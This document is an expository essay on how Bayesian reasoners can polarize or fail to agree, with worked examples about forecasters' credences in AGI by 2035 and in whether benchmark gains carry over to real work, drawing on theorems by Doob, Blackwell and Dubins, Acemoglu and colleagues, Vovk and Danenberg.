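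The same reasoning applies to AI forecasts. Let S be "AGI by 2035", T be "benchmark gains carry over to real work", and D be a large jump on a major benchmark. Two forecasters, Ann and Bob, agree on how probable the jump is in each of four cases. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Probability of the jump | AGI by 2035 | No AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Gains carry over to real work | 0.8 | 0.3 |
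| Gains don't carry over | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Ann has a credence of 0.7 in S and 0.9 in T. Bob has a credence of 0.2 in both. Each treats S and T as independent, so learning one would not change their credence in the other. Averaging over T gives each of them a likelihood ratio:

- Ann: P(D | S) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76, and P(D | not S) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34. The ratio is about 2.24.
- Bob: P(D | S) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48, and P(D | not S) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62. The ratio is about 0.77.

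When the jump comes, Ann's credence in AGI by 2035 rises from 0.7 to 0.84 and Bob's falls from 0.2 to 0.16. The gap between them grows from 50 points to 68. (Had no jump come, Ann would have had to lower her credence and Bob to raise his.)

With these numbers, anyone whose credence in T is above 0.375 becomes more confident in S, and anyone below it becomes less confident, whatever their opinion about AGI. If Ann and Bob swapped their views about benchmarks but kept their views about AGI, Ann's credence in S would fall to 0.64 and Bob's would rise to 0.36, so the same result with the same table would bring them closer together.

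The top row of the table is easy to accept because, if benchmarks track real ability, a large jump is more likely in a world that is on its way to AGI. The bottom row, where benchmarks are poor guides to AGI, needs more explanation because it makes a jump more likely when AGI is not coming. As suggested earlier, companies might concentrate on easily checked tasks when broader progress has stalled. If AGI were coming, the important work would go into abilities that the tests miss, so a jump in scores would be less likely. METR's warning about Anthropic's index makes part of this explanation credible, but doesn't show that stalled companies produce more jumps than successful ones.

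The polarization disappears without that story. Someone who thinks benchmark gains don't carry over might more naturally conclude that a jump isn't evidence about AGI either way, and put 0.55 in both cells of the bottom row. Ann's credence would then rise to 0.85 and Bob's to 0.23. The gap would still widen, but nobody who accepted this table could lower their credence in AGI because of the jump, however little they trusted benchmarks. Bob's credence falls only if the jump is at least 12.5 percentage points more probable without AGI than with it in the bottom row. A long-timeline forecaster who claims that a high score counts against early AGI therefore needs a reason beyond distrust of benchmarks, which only justifies leaving their credence unchanged.

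A different kind of background belief can also lower someone's credence. Benoît and Dubra (2019) prove in *Apparent Bias* that, in a two-by-two table like this one, a shared result can polarize two people only if it is "equivocal" or "unbalanced". Ann and Bob's jump is equivocal because it favors S in one row and counts against it in the other. An unbalanced result is more probable in either cell of one row than in either cell of the other, so it is strong evidence about the background matter.

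Suppose the background matter is whether the company tuned its model to the test. If it did, a jump has a probability of 0.9 with early AGI coming and 0.8 without. If it didn't, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2. The jump favors early AGI in both cases. But consider a forecaster who thinks companies mostly tune to the test when they are stuck, and puts the chance of tuning at 10% if early AGI is coming and 70% if it isn't. For this forecaster, the overall probability of a jump is 0.45 with early AGI coming and 0.62 without, so seeing one lowers their credence in early AGI. A second forecaster, who gives tuning a 50% chance either way, gets 0.65 and 0.50, so their credence rises. The two forecasters agree on how likely a jump is in each of the four cases, but disagree about whether tuning is a sign of trouble. That disagreement seems closer to what AI commentators argue about than the story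 behind Bob's bottom row.

### When the arrival year is the only unknown

Baliga and colleagues prove that polarization is impossible if people use Bayes' rule, only one unknown quantity affects the result, and everyone agrees on how probable the result is for each value of that quantity. The quantity can take any finite number of ordered values, such as years of arrival with "later or never" as the last value. Priors can differ as long as nobody rules out a value that someone else considers possible.

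The theorem uses a strict definition of polarization. One distribution is later than another if it gives no more probability to arrival by any date, and less for at least one date. Two forecasters polarize if the one with the later distribution moves later and the other moves earlier, though one of them may stay put. The theorem rules this out whatever their starting distributions.

The first and last values in the range show why. If one forecaster moves later, their probability for the first year can't have risen and their probability for "later or never" can't have fallen, so the result must be at least as probable given "later or never" as given the first year. If the other forecaster moves earlier, the reverse must hold. Since they agree on how probable the result is given each value, these two probabilities must be equal, and both forecasters must give the result that same probability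 overall, so neither changes their probability for the first year. The same argument then applies to the second year, the third and so on, so the result is equally probable given every year and neither forecaster moves at all.

But forecasters usually compare medians, or credences for one date, rather than whole distributions, and their medians or credences can still move apart. Suppose a result has a probability of 0.6 if AGI arrives by 2029, 0.2 if it arrives between then and 2045, and 0.6 if it arrives later or never. The result is then evidence for either early success or a long stall. Both forecasters below accept these probabilities and apply Bayes' rule.

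| Credence in AGI by the end of | Short-timeline forecaster | Long-timeline forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 40% to 55% | 10% to 14% |
| 2035 | 60% to 64% | 30% to 24% |
| 2045 | 80% to 73% | 55% to 36% |

On the question of AGI by 2035 alone, the two forecasters have polarized. Their medians have also moved apart, the first from the early 2030s to before 2030 and the second from before 2045 to after 2045. But their full distributions show that they learned the same thing, because both now think arrival by 2029 is more likely and arrival by 2045 is less likely. "AGI by 2035" is a yes-or-no question about a quantity with many possible values, so it has the structure of Jern and colleagues' second death-penalty network. That network can produce contrary updating only if the background variable has at least three values.

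Bob can move away from Ann because the scores depend on two unknowns, the arrival year and whether benchmark gains carry over. So they disagree about how probable the jump is for a given year, even though they agree about every cell of the table.

The theorem also assumes that both people have taken in the same evidence, but people can receive evidence without taking it in. *Belief patterns with information processing* (Vaccari, 2024) describes two people with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 in the same claim. They receive a report in two parts. The first part takes no effort to read and weakly supports the claim, while the second takes effort and counts more strongly against it. The second part is unlikely to change the confident person's decision, so they stop at 0.78. The first part makes the doubter less certain, so they read on and end at 0.14. Both behave sensibly, given the effort of reading.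 Forecasters who read only the announcement of a new model may move apart from those who also read its technical report for the same reason.

Baliga and colleagues also show that people who depart from Bayes' rule can polarize even in the case the theorem covers. The people they model dislike being unsure of probabilities, so they hedge their predictions. Two such people with strong opposing beliefs can move further apart after a result that is equally probable whichever side is right, but not after the result that most strongly favors one side.

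### Why views about benchmarks line up with views about AGI

Ann and Bob's different credences in T need not reflect prejudice. In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) show how private experience can produce polarization among people who start with identical priors. They compare it to a game in which two players each show a coin, and observers bet on whether the coins match. Suppose two observers each get a private hint about the first coin that is right 70% of the time, and one hint points to heads while the other points to tails. Both observers still give a match a 50% chance, because they know nothing about the second coin. When it is publicly revealed to be heads, the observer whose hint pointed to heads moves to 70% and the other moves to 30%, even though they agree about what the second coin shows.

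Forecasters can split in this way without any prior disagreement about AGI. Suppose two programmers both give AGI by 2035 a 50% chance. One has found AI systems very useful at work and has a credence of 0.9 that benchmark gains carry over, while the other has spent months correcting their mistakes and has a credence of 0.2. With Ann and Bob's table, a single benchmark jump moves the first programmer to 69% and the second to 44%. A pollster who had asked them only about AGI would see them agree before the jump and disagree after it, and might suspect that at least one of them was biased.

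Sharing information does not always end this kind of disagreement. In Andreoni and Mylovanov's experiment, a sizable minority of participants kept disagreeing even after they saw what the others in their group had done in every earlier round, which was enough to work out the others' private hints. On average, participants gave their own information more than twice the weight they gave that of the five others. Part of this came from people who had already made mistakes in the first round. Without them, the extra weight was about 50% and no longer statistically significant. Participants did not discount information in this way when they received it directly. This suggests that forecasters may benefit less from exchanging probabilities than from exchanging the experiences behind them.

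Private experience explains why some pairs of forecasters move apart, but not yet why whole camps do. If views about benchmarks were unrelated to views about AGI, a jump in benchmark scores would bring as many pairs together as it drove apart. Benoît and Dubra argue that most experiments on polarization treat whole groups moving apart as the sign of bias, and that earlier Bayesian models explained only why pairs diverge.

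One explanation for why people fall into opposing groups is the evidence they have seen before. In an experiment that Plous reported in 1991, people read about a false alarm that had briefly raised American readiness for nuclear war. Those who thought nuclear deterrence safe and those who thought it unsafe moved apart, as in his nuclear power experiment. Most of them had already known of the incident. On this explanation, people who cared mainly about whether safeguards work would have found such incidents reassuring and arrived with a favorable view of deterrence, while those who cared mainly about whether alarms malfunction would have arrived with an unfavorable one. Reading more details of the same kind then pushed each group further in its original direction.

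The two programmers show the same process at work. The first jump leaves the one who trusts benchmarks with the higher credence in AGI by 2035, and a second jump would raise that credence again while lowering the other's. After a few years of benchmark results, we should expect trust in benchmarks and short timelines to go together even if they began as unrelated opinions. (Whether this can continue forever is a separate matter.)

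Benoît and Dubra's model predicts that polarization is especially likely among experts who disagree despite knowing the same evidence, and among people with strong opinions. Both predictions fit AI forecasters well, but a theory of biased reasoning could predict the same things. The two theories make different predictions about unfamiliar evidence. If people interpret whatever they read as support for their existing view, any mixed evidence should divide the camps. In Benoît and Dubra's model, evidence unlike anything that shaped people's original opinions should not divide them according to those opinions, because there is no reason for their reactions to match their starting positions. We would therefore learn more about bias from forecasters' responses to a new kind of evidence, such as a large trial of AI systems in a previously untested kind of work, than from their responses to another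 benchmark.

### Whether people update as the networks predict

Jern and colleagues tested their account on 417 people recruited online, using the medical task that Gelpí and colleagues later repeated. Participants judged which of two types of disease a patient had, saw two conflicting test results and judged again.

In the polarization condition, the results should have made participants more certain, as in the later study. In the moderation condition, the results pointed to the rarer disease of the favored type and the more common disease of the other type, so participants should have become less certain. In the control condition, the results identified only the two types and should have had no effect. Before giving their final answer, some participants also had to say which test was more likely to be right.

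| Condition | Predicted response | Commonest response without the extra question | Commonest response with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization | More certain | Less certain (40%) | More certain (43%) |
| Moderation | Less certain | Less certain (52%) | Less certain (63%) |
| Control | No change | No change (42%) | No change or less certain (39% each) |

In the polarization condition without the extra question, the most common response was the opposite of what Bayes' rule required. With the question, the predicted response was the most common, but its lead could have been due to chance. The theory gets more support from the comparison with the control condition, because participants were significantly more likely to become more certain in the polarization condition, with or without the question. People therefore responded to the structure of the problem, but many also seem to have followed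 a simpler rule that conflicting results are a reason for doubt. Gelpí and colleagues also found that when people should have become less certain, they did so far more readily than they became more certain when they should have.

Gelpí and colleagues ran a second study with 1,206 adults to see whether a personal stake would change this. Participants judged the cause of a problem in their home state, such as acid lakes or a crop pest. Half of them learned that fixing one of the possible causes would raise their own taxes by 5%. This made the problem seem more relevant to them but didn't significantly change how they responded to the test results. A hypothetical tax is a weak substitute for a public reputation, so the study doesn't rule out motivated reasoning among forecasters.

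In *Rational Irrationality*, Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) applied the networks to climate change, a subject on which people already held strong views. They told representative samples of Australians and Americans about the scientific consensus on human-caused warming, and fitted a Bayesian network to the answers. The network included support for free markets, trust in climate scientists and belief in human-caused warming. Among Australians, the information raised acceptance of human-caused warming more for free-market supporters than for opponents, which narrowed the difference between them. Among Americans, the strongest free-market supporters became less accepting. In the fitted network, this decline came from a small number of conservatives who actively distrusted climate scientists and so took the scientists' agreement as evidence against human-caused warming.

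The climate study shows that the contrary updating Jern and colleagues describe can fit data on a real controversy, in one country and for a small part of the population. It can't show that these people were right to distrust the scientists, because Cook and Lewandowsky estimated the network from what participants believed, not from how climate scientists behave. Similarly, we would need evidence about how benchmark scores relate to real work to judge whose credence in T was reasonable, Ann's or Bob's.

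## Whether endless shared evidence must produce agreement

One benchmark jump pushed Ann and Bob further apart. Most people would expect a long run of releases to bring them back together, but the proven theorems that support this expectation have conditions that AI forecasts may not meet. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, trace a strong version of this view to the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote in 1954 that a person who gives the truth some probability will eventually learn it if the evidence is informative. Two such people who see the same evidence would then end up agreeing, however far apart they started.

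### Doob's theorem on learning the truth

Joseph Doob proved the basic result in 1949. Suppose the world is in some unknown state θ, and each state gives every possible observation a fixed probability, written P_θ. Once θ is fixed, the observations X₁, X₂ and so on are independent of one another. A person starts with a prior Π over the states. Doob also assumed that no two states give all observations the same probabilities, a condition that statisticians call identifiability:

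if θ ≠ θ′, then P_θ ≠ P_θ′

As Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, states the conclusion, there is a set of states with prior probability 1 on which the person learns the truth. If the true state θ is in that set, then for any region B around θ, however small,

Π(B | X₁, …, Xₙ) → 1 as n → ∞

with probability 1. In words, the posterior piles up around the true state.

Ann and Bob's original table meets these conditions. A jump had a probability of 0.8 if AGI is coming by 2035 and benchmark gains carry over to real work, and 0.3, 0.4 or 0.7 in the other three cases. Suppose releases continue forever, and each independently shows a jump with the probability listed for the true case. Because the four probabilities differ, Ann and Bob can work out which case is true from the long-run share of releases with a jump. Both gave every case some probability, so if the share settles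 at 80%, both become certain that AGI is coming by 2035.

Critics have objected to the phrase "a set with prior probability 1" because the person's own prior determines which states the theorem covers. Someone who puts all their probability on a single state satisfies the theorem but learns the truth only if that state is the true one. Miller replies that a well-chosen prior can make the exceptions negligible when finitely many numbers describe the state. He concedes that the theorem doesn't show whether a particular state is an exception. David Freedman showed in 1963 that when describing the state takes infinitely many numbers, the exceptions can be very numerous even under a prior that looks sensible.

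### Blackwell and Dubins on agreeing about the future

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people's predictions, without assuming that observations are independent. Let P and Q be the two people's probabilities for everything they might ever observe. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event A:

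d(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|

A distance of 0 means complete agreement, and a distance of 1 means that one person is certain of something to which the other gives no chance. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the theorem with a proof. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, and both people observe the same x₁, x₂ and so on, then

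d(P(· | x₁, …, xₙ), Q(· | x₁, …, xₙ)) → 0 as n → ∞

with probability 1 according to Q. So if P has ruled out nothing that Q considers possible, Q is certain that their predictions about the whole future will become almost identical. If neither has ruled out anything the other considers possible, both are certain of this.

The proof uses the ratio of the probabilities that the two people assigned to the observations so far. This ratio is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value under P equals its current value, and under the theorem's condition it converges to a limit. If their predictions still differed much, new observations would keep changing the ratio, so their predictions must converge.

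Merging can take a long time. QuantEcon simulates a skeptic who initially expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist who expects 89%, when the true figure is 65%. After 600 flips, their probabilities for the next flip differ by only about one percentage point. The total variation distance, which is the largest gap between their probabilities for any claim about the future, has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. They might still differ by that much on, for example, whether the long-run share of heads will exceed a certain figure. For this coin, the distance shrinks roughly as 5.85/√n, where n is the number of flips, so reducing it to 0.05 would take almost 14,000 flips.

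Under the theorem, any finite run of evidence can also still polarize people. Nielsen and Stewart add that polarization on one question is a poor guide to overall disagreement. The two polling experts moved apart on which party would win, but the total variation distance between their beliefs was 1/3 both before and after the primaries. With other priors, they would still move apart on that question while the distance fell from 5/8 to 1/3.

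### What it takes to rule nothing out

Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up the theorem as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data". "Not too opinionated" here stands for absolute continuity, which has little to do with how strongly people disagree. As Nielsen and Stewart observe, one person can give an event a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01 without violating the condition, but 0.000001 against 0 violates it. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) contains a proof that the condition is essentially necessary for merging, so a weaker one would not generally guarantee it.

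Two forecasters can violate the condition without either calling any record of releases impossible. Suppose each release comes with a new benchmark, so whether gains carry over is a new question each time. Regardless of what happened before, Ann always gives a probability of 0.9 that they do, and Bob always gives 0.2. With the original table, Ann then expects jumps in 76% of releases if AGI is coming and 34% if it isn't, while Bob expects 48% and 62%. If 16 of the first 20 releases show a jump, Ann's credence in AGI by 2035 rises from 0.7 to above 0.99 and Bob's falls from 0.2 to 0.01. If the share stays at 80%, they approach certainty in opposite answers, even though each conditionalizes correctly at every step. The theorem doesn't apply because each gives zero probability to every long-run share of jumps that the other considers possible. It also seems reasonable to criticize both for refusing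 to learn from experience how far to trust benchmarks.

Nielsen and Stewart work out what happens when absolute continuity holds only partly. They split one person's probabilities into two parts:

P = δP₁ + (1 − δ)P₂

Here P₁ is absolutely continuous with respect to the other person's Q, while P₂ gives probability 1 to an event that Q gives probability 0. Suppose both people can learn the same things and the evidence eventually settles every event in question. Then P must give probability δ to merging with Q and probability 1 − δ to "polarizing in the limit", meaning that the total variation distance rises towards 1. P gives probability 0 to any outcome in between, such as the distance settling at 0.6.

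Complete polarization sometimes makes little difference to forecasts. For example, suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance that jumps occur in exactly half of all releases and spreads the other 90% evenly over every share from 0 to 1. A colleague uses only the even spread and so gives no chance to exactly one half. Here δ is 0.9, so the first forecaster expects a 10% chance of complete polarization. If it happened, both would still end up giving the next release about a 50% chance of a jump. They would disagree only about whether the long-run share was exactly one half or very close to it, which no finite number of releases can settle.

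Nielsen and Stewart conclude that the promise of eventual consensus depends on an assumption that rationality doesn't require. The philosopher John Earman suggested that agreement about what has zero probability may help to define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this would make consensus within the community partly a matter of definition. They also stress that "with probability 1" means with probability 1 according to the person whose beliefs are in question. They cite Clark Glymour's point that the related theorems on learning the truth show that Bayesians are certain they will find it, not that they will. The coin that lands heads 65% of the time is a harmless example of this gap between what people are certain of and what is true. Neither the skeptic nor the optimist gave positive probability to exactly 65%, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't cover that coin,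 although a different theorem shows that their opinions still merge.

The theorem also requires AI forecasters to observe the same stream of evidence. If they choose different things to read, or if one stops reading early, the theorem gives no reason to expect them to agree.

### When two explanations fit the same record

People can agree completely about future observations and still disagree about what explains them. Suppose the question of whether gains carry over once again has a single, permanent answer, and Ann and Bob's original table is the same except that the probability of a jump is 0.8 instead of 0.7 if AGI is not coming and gains don't carry over. Jumps are then exactly as likely in that case as in the case where AGI is coming and gains do carry over.

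If 80% of releases show a jump, the record rules out two of the four cases but can never separate the remaining two, "AGI is coming and gains carry over" and "neither". These two are observationally equivalent, meaning that every possible observation has the same probability under both. Ann started with 0.63 on the first and 0.03 on the second, so her probability that AGI is coming ends at 0.63/0.66, or 0.95. Bob started with 0.04 and 0.64, so his ends at 0.04/0.68, or 0.06. Because identifiability fails, Doob's theorem no longer guarantees that either will learn the truth about AGI. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem still holds, because Ann and Bob both expect 80% of future releases to show a jump.

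The table below shows their credences in AGI by 2035 if exactly 80% of releases have shown a jump at each stage.

| Releases so far | Ann, original table | Bob, original table | Ann, changed table | Bob, changed table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| 200 | above 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
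| Without end | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.06 |

With the original table, Ann and Bob are certain to agree eventually, but after 20 releases they are 88 points apart, up from 50 at the start. An observer who had seen only their credences up to then could hardly tell which of the two tables they were using. Bob changes his mind so slowly because a probability of 0.8 is hard to distinguish from one of 0.7.

One kind of evidence may fail to distinguish two explanations that another kind separates easily. If Ann and Bob could find out directly whether benchmark gains carry over, for example by measuring what AI systems do in ordinary jobs, they would know at once which explanation was right. The philosopher Patrick Suppes wrote in 1966 that a well-designed experiment produces results clear enough to overwhelm differences between priors. Defenders of merging can therefore reply that the changed table shows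 benchmark releases are a badly designed experiment for this question, and that more releases would not improve it.

### When people are unsure what the evidence means

Ann and Bob agree exactly on how probable a jump is in each case. Acemoglu and colleagues asked what happens when people are slightly unsure of such numbers. Their model has two states, A and B, and two signals, a and b. In the standard version, everyone knows the probability of signal a in each state, which is above one half in state A and below one half in state B. They can then learn the state from the long-run share of signals that are a.

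In their own version, each person has a spread of opinion about what that share will be. Let f_A(ρ) be the probability density that a person gives to a long-run share ρ in state A, and f_B(ρ) the density in state B. After an endless run with share ρ, the person's odds on A are

f_A(ρ) / f_B(ρ) × prior odds on A

The fraction at the front is the limiting likelihood ratio. If both densities are positive everywhere, the ratio is never zero or infinite, so nobody becomes completely certain and the priors nearly always still affect beliefs. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this effect need not be tiny, even when people are almost sure what the share will be in each state.

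In an example adapted from theirs, two forecasters, Carol and Dan, have credences of 1/3 and 2/3 in early AGI. Carol expects 70% of releases to show a jump if early AGI is coming and 30% if it isn't. Dan expects 75% and 25%. Each allows for an error of half a percentage point either way and assigns a 1% probability to releases carrying no information, in which case any share is equally likely whether or not early AGI is coming.

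Suppose the share turns out to be 70%. Carol's limiting likelihood ratio is about 9,900, so her credence rises above 0.999. Dan considered 70% almost impossible in either state. The only explanation left to him is that releases carry no information, so he stays at 2/3. If the share were 75%, Dan would become almost certain and Carol would stay at 1/3, which would double the gap between them. Before seeing any releases, each is about 99% sure of learning the truth and equally sure that the other will not. This disagreement remains even if the error bands, the 1% and the difference between their expectations all shrink towards zero together, as long as the bands never overlap. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a similar construction exists close to every standard model.

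Dan's response is no stranger than what he would have done in the standard version, though it may look strange because 70% is close to what he expected from early AGI. In the standard version, he would have treated an endless run at 70% as bad luck and remained certain that the true share was 75%. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that people should question their model when the evidence contradicts it. In their example of a search for a secret nuclear weapons program, radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence that the program exists, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest a fault in the measurements. An unbroken run of record scores could likewise make a forecaster doubt the benchmarks.

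How much of this holds with more realistic opinions depends on the tails of the densities, which describe how quickly probability falls away from the expected share. If it falls exponentially, as on a bell curve, Dan finds a share of 70% surprising if early AGI is coming, but far more surprising if it isn't. As his uncertainty shrinks, the ratio of the first probability to the second grows without limit, and he ends up agreeing with Carol. If the tails follow a power law, the ratio stays fixed. A share of 70% is 5 points from what Dan expected with early AGI and 45 points from what he expected without it. If the density falls with the inverse square of that distance, the ratio is (45/5)², or 81, which would take him from even odds to 0.99. If Carol had expected 60% and Dan 80%, a share of 60% would give him a ratio of (40/20)², or 4. He would then end at 0.8, while Carol would become almost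 certain.

The disagreement can last, but with power-law tails it is large only if the forecasters had clearly different expectations. The result for Carol and Dan is stronger because each of them treats any share outside two narrow bands as equally likely in both states, so a share just outside a band gives them no evidence for either state. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the bands' sharp edges are not essential, because a smooth approximation would also leave a large disagreement. Power-law tails reasonably describe the beliefs of someone who doubts their own margin of error, because a bell curve whose width is itself uncertain can turn into the t-distribution, which has such tails. Forecasters who aren't sure how wrong they might be about benchmarks are therefore more prone to lasting disagreement than those with well-understood errors.

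None of this contradicts Blackwell and Dubins, because Carol and Dan end up with the same expectations about future releases and disagree only about what those releases show. The disagreement may also take time to appear. Acemoglu and colleagues calculated the expected gap between the beliefs of two people who knew the signal probabilities to about three digits. The gap shrank at first and began to grow rapidly only after about 30 observations. Ann and Bob, with their original table, instead move apart first and come together later.

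### What can be tested before the question resolves

Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, defends merging without assuming absolute continuity. He introduces a sceptic who bets play money against two forecasters at their own odds. The sceptic has a strategy that guarantees that either the forecasts for the whole future converge, or the sceptic's winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit, which discredits that forecaster. This improves on a theorem about what people expect to happen, because the guarantee holds whatever the observations are.

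The strategy is easiest to follow for a single release. Suppose one forecaster gives a jump an 80% chance and another gives it 50%. The sceptic stakes one unit against each, with these returns:

| Outcome | Return against the 80% forecaster | Return against the 50% forecaster | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 5/6 | 4/3 | 10/9 |
| No jump | 5/3 | 2/3 | 10/9 |

Each bet is fair according to the forecaster who accepts it, but the product of the two returns is 10/9 whatever happens. If the forecasters keep disagreeing by this much and the sceptic keeps reinvesting, the product exceeds 400 after 57 releases, so at least one stake has grown at least 20-fold. If a forecaster's probabilities were correct, the stake against them would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of growing that much. It typically takes fewer than 57 releases. If jumps occur 80% of the time, for example, the stake against the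 50% forecaster grows 20-fold after about 20 releases on average.

Vovk can therefore give explicit bounds for predictions one step ahead, and these bounds apply to finite records. His result for long-range forecasts has no such bound, and he calls finding one an important direction for research. A credence in AGI by 2035 is a long-range forecast, and forecasters who disagree sharply about it may differ very little about the next release. When Ann and Bob judge each new benchmark afresh, they approach opposite certainties about AGI while assigning probabilities of 0.76 and 0.62 to the next jump. With a difference this small, the sceptic would need about 260 releases to guarantee a 20-fold gain. With the changed table, Ann and Bob eventually make identical predictions about releases, and the sceptic wins nothing more.

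Limit theorems are a poor guide to how much AI forecasters should agree now. In the original example, if 80% of releases show a jump, Bob needs about 108 of them to reach even odds on AGI by 2035. At ten comparable releases a year, that would take almost 11 years, and the deadline would pass first. That rate is optimistic, since developers change their methods and evaluators replace benchmarks that have become too easy. Doob's theorem assumes that observations come from one fixed source. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem allows the source to change, but with each new kind of test, one forecaster may rule out something another considers possible.

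People can eventually see whether a dated forecast came true, which is an advantage over the hypotheses in these theorems. If Ann and Bob agree beforehand on what would count as AGI, they can check on the last day of 2035 whether it has arrived, and their opinions about benchmarks will no longer matter.

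## Moving apart on several questions at once

With the changed table, the endless run of releases that drove Ann and Bob apart on AGI also did so on benchmarks. Ann's credence that benchmark gains carry over to real work rose from 0.9 to 0.95, while Bob's fell from 0.2 to 0.06. Until now the benchmark question has been only a background belief that explains a split over AGI, but forecasters also argue about it in its own right.

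Danenberg's *Bayesian Polarization* (2026) shows that people who share all their evidence and follow Bayes' rule can polarize on every question at once and stay polarized forever. Baliga and colleagues had ruled this out when there is only one unknown, and other work had suggested that people who polarize on one question must also be unsure about a separate side question. Danenberg finds that they can polarize on the side question too, though within limits.

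### Evidence that two answers match

In Danenberg's example, two people are unsure which economic policy and which immigration policy are best. Each question has a liberal and a conservative answer.

| Best policies | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal on both | 3/8 to 3/4 | 1/8 to 1/4 |
| Liberal on the economy only | 1/4 to 0 | 1/4 to 0 |
| Liberal on immigration only | 1/4 to 0 | 1/4 to 0 |
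| Conservative on both | 1/8 to 1/4 | 3/8 to 3/4 |

Before the evidence, the first person's credence in the liberal answer to each question is 3/8 + 1/4, or 5/8, and the second person has the same credence in each conservative answer. Both then learn only that the two answers match, from evidence that is equally probable whether both are liberal or both are conservative. They cross out the two middle rows and double the probabilities in the others. On both questions, the first person's credence in the liberal answer rises to 3/4, as does the second person's credence in the conservative answer.

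The forecasters move apart even though the evidence favors neither side. Each had put half their probability on mixed answers, and within that half, yes and no were equally likely on either question, which kept their credences close to 50%. Once the evidence rules out mixed answers, each forecaster is left with their existing view of the matching answers, where they favored opposite sides by three to one.

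The calculation is even simpler for a forecaster who initially treats the two questions as independent. Once they learn that the answers match, their new odds on both questions are the product of their old odds on each. Ann's odds of 7 to 3 and 9 to 1 give 21 to 1, or 95%, the same as with the changed table. A forecaster with short timelines and little faith in benchmarks, whose credences are 0.7 and 0.2, would end at 37% on both. No one can keep a mixed position, because anyone who knows that two answers match must have the same credence in each.

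For AI forecasters, such evidence might come from research into why systems with high test scores still fail in ordinary jobs. Suppose researchers trace the failures to one weakness, such as an inability to recover from rare errors, and find that it also keeps AI from doing AI research unaided. If developers overcome it, benchmark gains will carry over to ordinary jobs and AGI will probably follow. If they don't, neither will happen. The research links the two questions but doesn't indicate whether developers will succeed. On both questions, a forecaster who started at 5/8 would move up to 75%, and one who started at 3/8 would move down to 25%.

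Real findings would be less conclusive. If this finding were only twice as probable when the answers match as when they differ, the forecasters would move to 67% and 33%. It might also be evidence that developers will succeed, since a weakness that researchers can identify may be easier to fix. If the finding still ruled out mixed answers but were more than 1.8 times as probable given success as given failure, the skeptical forecaster's credence would rise too, and the forecasters would not polarize.

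### Which evidence can keep people apart

Danenberg also works out which evidence can leave people polarized however long it continues. In the end, such evidence narrows the possibilities to a set of observationally equivalent cases, so the outcome depends only on people's priors and on which cases survive. Take two questions, each with a finite number of answers ordered from low to high. Apart from borderline situations in which the two priors partly coincide, the surviving cases can polarize people on both questions if and only if they meet three conditions:

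- Spanning: the lowest and highest answers to each question appear both among the surviving cases and among the eliminated ones. If the evidence ruled out "later or never" as an arrival date, for example, a long-timeline forecaster could not move later across the whole distribution.
- Balance: the evidence does not point to one end of both questions. It would do so if, for some choice of cut-offs, every case that is low on both questions survived and every case that is high on both was eliminated, or the reverse.
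- Non-compensation: the evidence does not force a trade-off between the questions. It would do so if, for some choice of cut-offs, every surviving case were high on one question and low on the other.

With two yes-or-no questions, only "the answers match" and "the answers differ" meet the first condition, and only "the answers match" also meets the third. Evidence that the answers differ can't polarize people, because it makes each person's two credences add up to 1. For the higher person's credences to rise to that total and the lower person's to fall to it, the higher person's must have added up to at most 1 beforehand and the lower person's to at least 1. This is impossible, because the higher person started higher on both questions.

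When the questions have more than two answers, people can polarize without learning that the answers match. Suppose AGI might arrive soon, in the middle of the century or much later, and benchmark gains might carry over fully, partly or hardly at all. A long-timeline forecaster puts 45% on "much later, partly", 45% on "mid-century, hardly at all" and 10% on "soon, fully". A short-timeline forecaster puts 45% on "soon, partly", 45% on "mid-century, fully" and 10% on "much later, hardly at all". (Each also gives the other combinations a tiny probability.) Evidence then rules out "soon, fully" and "much later, hardly at all". Each forecaster had put 10% on the one of these that favoured the other's view, so they move apart on both questions.

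Danenberg compares the balance condition to balanced news coverage, and describes how the tobacco industry used American broadcasters' duty of fairness to prolong the controversy over smoking. The comparison is loose, because the condition concerns what the evidence itself supports, while the evidence on smoking was lopsided and viewers received a misleading selection of it. Evidence that clearly favors one side on both questions can't keep rational people polarized.

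The more likely this kind of polarization is, the smaller it can be. In the original two-policy example, the two people have a 50% chance of polarizing, and the gap between them grows by 25 percentage points. If both are instead already 90% sure that the answers match, the chance rises to 90%, but the gap grows by only five points.

### The limit on combinations

Danenberg considers three standards for moving apart on several questions. The weakest requires people to move apart on each question taken alone, and the two stronger ones also require them to move apart on combinations of answers. The table below shows the standards for two yes-or-no questions when Ann's probabilities rise and Bob's fall. Each row includes the requirements in the rows above it.

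| Ann and Bob move apart on | After one piece of evidence | After endless evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each question separately | Possible | Possible |
| "Yes to both" as well | Possible | Impossible |
| "Yes to at least one" as well | Impossible | Impossible |

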